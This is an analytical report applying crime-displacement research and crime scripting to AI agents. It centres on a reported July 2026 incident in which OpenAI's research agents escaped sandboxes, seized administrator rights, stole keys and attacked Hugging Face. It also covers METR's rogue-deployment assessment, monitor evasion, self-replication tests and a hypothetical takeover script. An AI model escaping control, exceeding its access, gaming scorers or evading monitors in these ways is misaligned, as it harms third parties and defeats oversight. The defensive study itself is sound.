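OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually found such links. According to OpenAI, both investigations found the same stolen credentials and the same Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service. If Hugging Face had already identified that name and mentioned it when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, OpenAI might have recognised its agents two days before they read secrets from OpenAI's own store. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

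The owners of other affected services may have waited longer to be notified. In late July, about two weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents, Fortune reported that OpenAI had said it would notify service owners directly. Owners can't cancel a leaked credential they don't know about, so it may be worth warning them before an investigation is complete.

Sharing complete logs can expose customers' data, trade secrets and working credentials. HiddenLayer found a database credential with no expiry date among the agents' files and withheld it from its public report. Hugging Face valued analysing its logs on its own computers partly because no credentials had to leave them. Companies can reduce the risk by first exchanging only account names, network addresses and coded fingerprints of stolen keys. Even this takes staff time, and a small free service may have nobody to answer an urgent request.

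### Should agents carry identification?

Identifying the agent would help a company find out whom to contact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running agent a persistent identifier, since thousands of copies can share a model's name. It also recommends logging agents' actions and the messages between them, and deciding in advance who is accountable for what.

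*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to trace an agent on request. A company that sees harmful activity would send details to the AI provider, which would match them to a session and account. The provider could then warn the operator, stop the agent or preserve evidence. The agent would not have to disclose its operator's identity to every website it visited.

The main privacy objection is that a permanent public identifier could let companies follow a person's agents across shops, medical sites and political forums. Tracing on request is a reasonable answer, but it still requires the provider to keep records that connect activity to accounts, and someone has to decide which requests are valid. A false report could expose an innocent user or interrupt legitimate work.

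Companies would also have to agree on how to do it. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating work from a person to an agent and then to other agents. It also found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a company that can trace an agent may still not know who must pay for the damage.

Krook doubts that identifiers would make punishment effective, because a user can start a new agent with a new identifier. This is a strong objection to banning agents one at a time, but it matters less during an attack, when the aim is to find someone who can stop the running agent.

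Criminals can avoid a provider's tracing system by running an open model themselves. Relays make tracing harder even when the provider cooperates. Hugging Face might have traced a request only as far as the application on Modal, and would then have needed the application owner's logs to trace it back to OpenAI. Tracing through each additional service requires usable records and someone there who will respond before the agent moves on.

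## Does a blocked agent stop or find another way?

When OpenAI's agents were blocked in July 2026, they sometimes stopped and sometimes found another way. After OpenAI repaired its package service, the agents found a new way onto the internet and later a new way to gain administrator rights. But when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of them only waited or reported a dead end. Criminologists have studied the same question in people for decades and found that blocked offenders find another way less often than is commonly believed.

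### Displacement and its opposite

Suppose a car park puts up a barrier and hires a guard. If a thief responds by stealing a car somewhere else, or in another way, the crime has been displaced. The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which prevention also reduces crime it did not target. Thieves may avoid the surrounding streets too, because they don't know how far the guard patrols or the whole area no longer seems worth the effort.

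In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) looked for both effects in 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluations allowed more than one check, so they made about 570 checks in all. The table shows their results, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports them, alongside invented examples from the car park.

| What changes | What the thief might do | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
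|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Go to another car park | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Steal bags from parked cars | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Pick older cars without immobilisers | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Use a stolen key instead of forcing the lock | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Return after the guard's shift | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| Offender | Give up, and another thief steps in | Not listed | – | – |

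Overall, 26% of the checks found displacement and 27% found diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says two reviewers judged whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" either effect, and it recommends using the figures only as a general guide. The percentages don't measure how much crime moved, but Guerette and Bowers could compare amounts in 13 of the studies. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

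Eck's 1993 review of 33 studies also found little or no displacement in 91% of them. An evaluation of a British neighbourhood programme found diffusion in 23% of 383 surrounding zones and displacement in 2%. The European Crime Prevention Network's 2022 overview, *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, lists diffusion and offenders giving up as outcomes that often outweigh displacement.

The figures may be too low, because displaced crime is easy to miss. A thief may move to a district whose police don't share data, or take up a crime that few victims report. There is also little evidence about changes of method, which matter most for agents because an agent can change its method by writing a different command. Only 49 of the checks concerned method, while almost half concerned place.

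According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on an offender's motivation, how well the offender knows the alternatives, and whether any are close by. Commuters who can no longer speed on their usual road are unlikely to look for a less convenient one. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs are more likely to look for another way to offend. When offenders do switch, they usually stay close to the places and methods they already know.

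### After police close a website

Online crime is a closer comparison for agents, since a seller can move to a new web address within a day. Police have repeatedly closed "booters", services that charge a few dollars to flood someone's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the closure of 15 booter sites in December 2018. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one service was soon running again at a new address.

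A larger operation followed four years later. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022, which took about half of the active booters offline, and another 13 in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results in several ways, and the answers differ greatly:

- **Sites.** Over half of the services in the first wave came back, typically within a day. Every service in the second wave came back, typically within two days.
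- **Visitors.** The services that returned had 80–90% less web traffic, even though the new sites closely resembled the old ones.
- **Attacks.** The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. The second wave had little effect.

The police operation reduced attacks for several weeks. The number of attacks is the best measure of its effect because it includes attacks by customers who moved to a competitor. The operation would look like a failure if judged only by the number of websites, but a triumph if judged only by the number of visitors.

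Illegal marketplaces show a similar pattern. When the drug market Archetyp went offline in June 2025, sellers reappeared on forums within hours and began moving to other markets, according to the Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. Their destinations may be predictable, since *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) found that sellers' movements between markets before a police operation predicted their movements after it.

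One operation seems to have disrupted sellers more than an ordinary closure does. In July 2017, the FBI shut down the market AlphaBay without announcing it, and many users fled to a competitor called Hansa. Dutch police were secretly running Hansa and revealed this when they closed it after 27 days. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) traced 220 sellers who joined a third market that summer. Of these, 131 had sold on AlphaBay, Hansa or both, but only 2% of the 220 came from Hansa alone.

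Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that the infiltration frightened sellers into abandoning their old identities, along with the reputations that attracted buyers. The remaining 89 sellers had no traceable history, and a handful of sellers had tried to start over but gave themselves away, for example by reusing an email address. But the 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hansa had been a small market before AlphaBay's users arrived. Some of the 89 may also have been real newcomers.

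### How OpenAI's agents responded to blocks

The table lists seven blocks that OpenAI's agents met in July, drawn from the accounts by OpenAI and METR.

| Block | What happened next | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rebuilds the package service, 6 July | Three attempts to reach the internet fail that day; agents get out on 8 July through another flaw in the service | About 47 hours |
| The rebuild erases the message board | Agents start a new one on 8 July, using folder names instead of files | Less than three days |
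| The rebuild closes the known route to administrator rights | Agents fail to regain them at first, then succeed on 13 July through a different flaw | About a week |
| Network controls deny an agent internet access, 9 July | The same agent gets out through the package service | No |
| Hugging Face rejects some requests from OpenAI's servers as automated, 10 July | Agents use the application on Modal as a relay | No |
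| Hugging Face's permissions deny an agent wider access to a cluster | Other agents get wider access with other credentials | Only for that agent |
| Hugging Face cancels keys and cuts off access, 13 July | Some agents wait; one tells the others that its key no longer works | Yes, as far as the records show |

The 47 hours make the first repair look stronger than it was. OpenAI did not resume its hacking tests until 7 July, and the first runs in METR's records began at about 21:00 that day. Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 the next day, so the repaired service may have withstood only about three hours of testing. METR's records don't cover every agent, so some runs may have started earlier.

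A block can seem to hold because agents aren't trying to get past it, which may partly explain why the repair to administrator rights lasted longer. METR found that the agents' hacking effort shifted from the package service to Hugging Face on 11 July and returned to the package service by 13 July, when they regained those rights.

Like human offenders, the agents mostly stayed close to what they knew. Their new internet route, message board and administrator access all involved the package service that OpenAI had just repaired. They may have returned to it because it was familiar, but it was also one of the few things they could reach from their sandboxes. Either way, defenders had reason to watch the repaired service first.

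Two other things contributed to the final block. Most of the runs had already ended on 12 July, which left a much smaller group of agents to stop. Hugging Face also asked Modal to shut the agents out of the application they had been using as a relay, so it closed a likely way back to the target at about the same time as the target itself.

### The keys that earlier agents left behind

On 13 July, agents had to find an unknown flaw in the package service and build an attack that used it before they could steal the key that signs administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different model reused this key with much less work, because the material needed to decrypt it and the code for forging credentials were in storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

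This is displacement from one offender to another. When police arrest a burglar, a successor usually has to learn the trade and find the tools, but the agents of 19 July inherited both the knowledge and the tools from their predecessors. They could also create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting a single account would not have locked them out.

Agents' habits can persist through training, as well as through the files they leave behind. OpenAI trained its research model while earlier agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet through the package service. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents, which probably made the model more likely to think of a message board during the tests. The rebuild on 6 July erased the old messages but could not remove what the model had learned.

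### Why agents might move on more readily than people

The old argument that a blocked offender will go elsewhere applies better to an agent trained to persist than to a casual thief. A shoplifter who meets a new security gate has to decide whether another shop is worth the journey, while an agent can test dozens of alternatives in a few minutes with little effort. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

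Shared notes make the search even more efficient. The booters lost most of their visitors when they changed address, but an agent that finds a replacement can tell hundreds of others at once. The comparison with Hansa suggests that a defender might undermine such a group by making its members distrust each other. However, after one of OpenAI's agents accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. Within about an hour, at least one agent was checking the signatures. At least 19 agents adopted the method that day, although METR also found one that trusted a signature without checking it.

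News of failure can also spread and discourage other agents. Early on 9 July, some agents wanted to force their containers to restart because they hoped it would help them cheat. One volunteered to try and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others declared its loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. After that, METR found, agents became much more cautious about forcing restarts. This resembles the discouragement behind diffusion of benefits, since one failure deterred agents that had not experienced it.

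### Why they might move on less

A burglar who wants money can rob almost any house. An agent with a fixed task may have far fewer suitable targets, because only certain systems hold what it needs. In May, one of OpenAI's agents needed a particular protein database that no other file could replace. Such an agent has much more reason to change its method than its target. An agent that can use any working password, by contrast, may find thousands of substitutes.

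Agents also run on limited budgets, so a run stops if failed attempts use up its budget. This limit is weaker when the budget is large or when the agent hands over to another agent, as happened between the two coordinators of the message board.

The biggest difference is that a developer can stop all its agents at once. Police can't do that to every thief who learned from the same teacher. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind the attack, and it locked away the models themselves. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Even so, OpenAI found another version of the model still in light use on 29 July.

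A company under attack from a criminal's agents has no such switch. The criminal can restart the agents, increase their budget or change models, so displacement is likely to be a greater problem for that company than for a developer with runaway tests.

### How much can one incident show?

The displacement rate among the seven blocks in the table can't be compared with Guerette and Bowers's 26%, because OpenAI and METR described the events that mattered to the attack, and such accounts are less likely to include a block that stopped an agent permanently. OpenAI mentions various other unsuccessful attempts but doesn't list them.

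The number of agents doesn't solve this problem, because almost all of those that took part in the attack ran on one model and they copied each other's methods. If one agent found a way round a block and 300 followed, that is closer to one observation than to 301. That model was also unusually persistent, so other models may give up sooner.

No comparison group faced the same tasks without the blocks, so it is hard to tell how much any block slowed the attack. Nobody measured diffusion either: closing one route may have led some agents to return to their assigned task, but neither account gives a number.

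The incident shows that agents can get around several kinds of block within days, and that later agents can reuse what earlier ones stole. Defenders should plan for both, without assuming that either will always happen.

### Choosing a block that lasts

A block lasts longer when it removes something that is slow to replace, as with the spam sellers' banks. A second unknown flaw in the same service is hard to find, but OpenAI's agents found one. They had no replacement, however, for the computing power they ran on. For a company other than the developer, the nearest equivalent is to remove what an intruder needs from the system, for example by keeping secrets off a machine so that an agent can't get them from it, whichever flaw it finds.

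The clean-up should cover anything that would make the next agent's work easier. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. A stolen key also has to be invalidated, because copies may exist elsewhere even after the files are deleted. OpenAI's agents had sent the signing key to an outside site, so the service had to stop accepting credentials signed with it. If the model learned the behaviour in training, the developer also has to correct the model or keep it out of similar tests.

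After a change, the defender should count how often agents reach the harmful result by any route. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test runs reach the internet, 50 through a package service and ten through a web service. The defender blocks the package service, and in the next 1,000 runs, 35 reach the internet, all through the web service. The block would look like a complete success if the defender counted only the package service. Across both routes, the number of runs that reached the internet fell by 42%, from 60 to 35. That reduction is still worthwhile, but the web service now needs attention.

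A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a repair works. On 6 July, all three recorded attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. If each attempt had a 63% chance of success, three failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³), so the repair could still be very weak. If 300 attempts had all failed, the same reasoning would put the plausible upper limit on the success rate at about 1%. At that rate, tens of thousands of agents making one independent attempt each could still succeed hundreds of times.

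The defender also has to keep counting attacks after a block, because its effect can fade. Two weeks after the first seizure of booter sites, attacks were probably still below their usual level, but a month later the effect was gone. A new agent model is another reason to repeat the test, because it may find a route that the previous one missed.

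## Can a script be written for an attack that has not happened yet?

Analysts usually base a crime script on a record of what an offender did, but the most serious cases involving AI agents have few or no precedents. There is no well-documented case, for example, of an agent that copied itself out of its developer's control and kept running after people tried to stop it. An analyst can still write a script for such an attack by working backwards from the outcome.

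An analyst can work out the steps of a crime from its goal without having watched a particular offender. For a stolen car to reach a buyer abroad, someone has to put it on a ship, which requires export papers, which require a false identity for the car. *Goal driven crime scripting framework* (Dehghanniri, 2020) likewise starts from the offender's goals. The analyst then fills in each scene from partial cases, such as an incident that stopped halfway or a laboratory test of a single step.

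### Working back from an escaped agent

Suppose the outcome is that copies of an agent keep running although its developer wants them stopped. METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI lists nine routes to a later catastrophe, and two of them lead to this outcome. An agent could copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers elsewhere, or it could run without permission on the developer's own computers. The table treats these routes as two tracks of one script. Its entries are inferences about what each scene would require.

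| Scene, starting from the end | Outside track | Inside track |
|---|---|---|
| Survive a shutdown | Computers the developer can't switch off | Agents the developer overlooks or can't stop |
| Stay hidden | Computer owners who don't notice the extra activity | Gaps in monitoring, or a way to fool it |
| Run the copies | Powerful chips and the software to use them | A way to start agents without approval |
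| Get the model | A copy of the weights | Access to the model where it already runs |
| Gain access | A way out of the developer's network and into another | Wider permissions than the task needs |
| Begin | A goal that running longer or on more computers would serve | The same |

Guarding the weights would block the outside track but not the inside one. Both tracks need computing power that nobody is checking, so a complete list of running models, kept by whoever owns the computers, could be a choke point. Such a list is hard to keep complete. OpenAI, for example, found a version of its research model still in use after the July shutdown.

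### METR's assessment of the inside track

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the inside track. It assesses whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. The report organises the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, terms more familiar from criminal investigations.

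"Means" covers the harmful actions agents can take. METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

Motive means whether agents might attempt an attack. To assess it, METR relied mostly on real incidents, such as those in its catalogue, and on the incentives that training creates. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

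Opportunity depends on the safeguards. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming, and METR says they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. An AI model's written reasoning is equivalent to those notes, and the most advanced models still needed it for hard tasks, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to fool the monitors. This holds only where someone monitors the reasoning, and before July OpenAI had given less attention to its research workloads than to its coding agents.

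METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Hiding from an investigation and surviving a shutdown attempt are the last two scenes in the script, and a company can prepare for them by practising investigations and building tools that stop many agents at once. But an investigation begins only when somebody suspects something, so the finding is less reassuring about a deployment that nobody is looking for.

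The assessment also depended on the companies' goodwill, since any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### What the July intrusion changed

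METR's assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, less than four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack provided real evidence for the middle steps of the script. Agents escaped their sandboxes, gained wider access and ran code on another company's computers. They also kept projects going after individual agents' runs had ended.

The attack was not clearly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew they were running, although it didn't know what they were doing. The agents also depended on those authorised runs, and the attack slowed when many of them ended on 12 July. It is less clear what the agents did next inside OpenAI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation.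 The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence doesn't rule out a persistent rogue deployment, or even the theft of the model's weights, but he doubted that either had happened because the consequences would be obvious by now. That is a good reason to doubt a large, aggressive deployment, but a small, quiet one might leave no obvious consequences.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, not a large group working together. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra predicts that agents will probably be capable of a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

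In Cotra's sketch of what could follow, the agents bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. The company hands over more of its work to the agents, until they control its operations and the development of later models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems.

This script is hypothetical. Its first scene resembles things that agents did in July, but nobody has seen the later scenes, which Cotra calls plausible without giving a date. The later scenes also require people to keep supplying computing power and handing over work, so each includes a decision that people could make differently. The agents' motive would have to change too, because the July agents were trying to beat an automated scorer and, as Cotra notes, weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

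### Testing one scene at a time

Capability tests provide evidence about scenes that no incident has reached. RepliBench, a 2025 test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on a computer and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The scoring allowed ten attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also never tested the parts as one sequence.

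Air and colleagues at Palisade Research did test the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. The table shows how many runs reached each step, excluding those in which the agent refused.

| Step reached | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
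| Full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Model files copied | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Copy started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

In May 2025, most runs failed at the copying step, so an analyst using these results would have chosen it as the choke point. Six months later, most runs got past that step and failed at the last one. By February 2026, no step stopped many runs. A choke point that exists only because agents lack a skill may therefore last just a few months.

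The Claude models copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. Stealing the weights of a leading closed model would add a scene that this experiment left out. The targets were also easy, since each had one simple weakness, had no defensive software, and held the login details the agent needed. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding computers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

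Open models can copy their own weights. In one demonstration, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, broke into a second computer and installed itself there. The copy attacked a third computer, and its copy attacked a fourth. The chain crossed three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The demonstration proves that such a chain is possible, but it doesn't measure how often one would work.

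In the experiment, the larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but it started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying in only 15 of those 30. An attack can therefore fail between two steps that an agent is able to perform, and testing each step separately can miss this. A script assembled from separately tested skills needs to include the transitions between them.

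For network intrusions, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Results improved steadily as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

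AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. No model had completed the industrial attack before. An earlier version of the same model had done worse, so a defender who repeats tests only when a model with a new name comes out could miss an improvement. The networks had no active defences, and the agents started with access to them.

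More recent results suggest that evasion is still the hardest scene for an agent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its score for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Its evasion score barely changed, from 51% to 52%. The model also did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This fits METR's finding that agents were weak at stealth, and supports spending money on detection. But a 52% success rate is still dangerous if an agent can make many attempts and nobody responds to the failures.

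None of these tests shows that an agent would start the script unprompted. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running. An analyst should therefore record motive separately from ability, along with the situation that produced the motive.

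### What makes a hypothetical script good?

Criminologists have found faults even in scripts of crimes that have already happened. Ekblom and Gill found that fitting actions into the stages of the universal script could take more work than analysing the actions themselves. They also doubted that one script can cover many routes without becoming too vague.

A script of a past attack follows the route that worked, and hindsight can make that route look inevitable. A hypothetical script has no actual route to follow, so it can include anything the analyst imagines and leave out whatever the analyst doesn't think of.

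AI models may help find the tracks that a script omits. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a computer system to reach other users' data. The route combined five steps and cost less than £150 to find. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Defenders can use such a search to add tracks before an attacker finds them.

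In 2013, Hervé Borrion proposed 12 criteria for judging a script: typology, traceability, transparency, consistency, context, completeness, parsimony, precision, uncertainty, usability, ambiguity and accuracy. Some of these conflict. For example, a complete script of an agent's options would be far too long to use, so the writer has to sacrifice some completeness for parsimony. Nobody can check the accuracy of a hypothetical script before such an attack happens.

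Traceability and uncertainty matter most for such a script, so the analyst should state what evidence supports each scene and how strong it is. In the script of an escaped agent, "gain access" is supported by a real incident, "run the copies" by laboratory tests against easy targets, and "survive a shutdown" by expert judgement. Without this information, a reader might give all six scenes the same weight because they appear in the same table.

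Meeting the criteria would make a script clearer, but it wouldn't show that the script prevents anything.

### Can anyone script an agent that improvises?

Campedelli questions whether machines will simply mimic humans, and whether theories of human crime can explain what happens when autonomous agents interact. Agents that learn from each other may behave in ways nobody programmed. Doubts about whether agents weigh risks like a rational offender are part of this problem. A more specific objection to scripts is that the original ones described routines people follow out of habit, while an agent can work out a new sequence each time.

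The July attack shows how human expectations can mislead an analyst. Cotra, like many others, first assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, as a cheating student might, but most were looking for information about the scorer. An analyst who had made the same assumption when writing a script in advance would probably have focused on protecting the answers.

Agents can also be more predictable than people in some ways. Hundreds of the agents in July ran on the same model and copied each other's methods, whereas hundreds of burglars would have different skills and experience. This predictability may disappear when a developer replaces the model.

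An attack's requirements can stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes, which is the best reply to the objection. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, agents transferred the model files in several ways and set up each copy differently. Some downloaded the files from a public website instead of copying them from the first computer, although nobody had suggested it. A defender looking for one specific command would have missed many of these runs. But every copy of the larger model needed about 119 gigabytes of files and a computer with enough memory to run it.

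Ekblom and Gill recommend looking for points where an offender's needs conflict, such as speed and stealth. An agent copying a 119-gigabyte model faces this conflict. The transfer takes about 16 minutes at a billion bits per second, but it may stand out. At a million bits per second it is easier to miss but takes 11 days. A limit on outgoing traffic forces the slower transfer, whichever method the agent invents, but it doesn't help if the agent can download the same model from a public website.

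SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* supports this reply. It concludes that the July attacker used known methods, although its speed and autonomy were new. Familiar defenses, such as isolating the systems that run outsiders' code, therefore still applied.

Requirements can also change, but more slowly. The larger Qwen model needed two high-end chips, which cost $5–8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B needed one, at $1–2 an hour, and succeeded more often (33% of runs against 19%). An analyst should therefore date each requirement and describe it by its purpose. "Needs a computer that can run the model" will probably stay true longer than "needs two high-end chips".

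### Testing the script

An analyst can test a hypothetical script by using it to predict the next incident. The analyst publishes the expected scenes in advance, and someone else compares them with what happens. Suppose the script lists ten scenes, the next incident has eight, and six appear in both. The script included 75% of the incident's scenes (6 of 8), and 60% of the scenes it listed occurred (6 of 10). Both figures matter because a useless script that listed every conceivable scene would still score 100% on the first.

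The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that the next incident will repeat the scenes of July. Cotra's forecast has a date but would be harder to score, since agents could become capable of a rogue deployment without ever starting one. Scoring it would require an agreed test of that ability.

Defenders can learn more quickly from a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. The red team runs the same attack with and without the measure chosen from the script, in random order, and counts how often the attack reaches the harmful result by any route. If the measure cuts the success rate from 40% to 20%, the red team needs about 80 runs with it and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test with only ten runs of each, the number of attempts AISI reported for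 each range, would usually miss the difference.

METR has built part of such a test for the scene in which an agent has to stay hidden. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), agents attempted a secret second task alongside an ordinary one while another model tried to catch them. METR compared weaker and stronger monitors and measured how much reading the agent's reasoning helped the monitor. A developer could use this design to find out whether a better monitor is worth its cost.

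These comparisons test the measure, but a good security team might have chosen it without a script. To test the script itself, researchers could give all teams the same budget and randomly assign some to write a script before choosing their defences, while the others work as usual. The same red team would then attack both groups' systems. Trials with people are feasible in this field. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, half with AI tools and half without.
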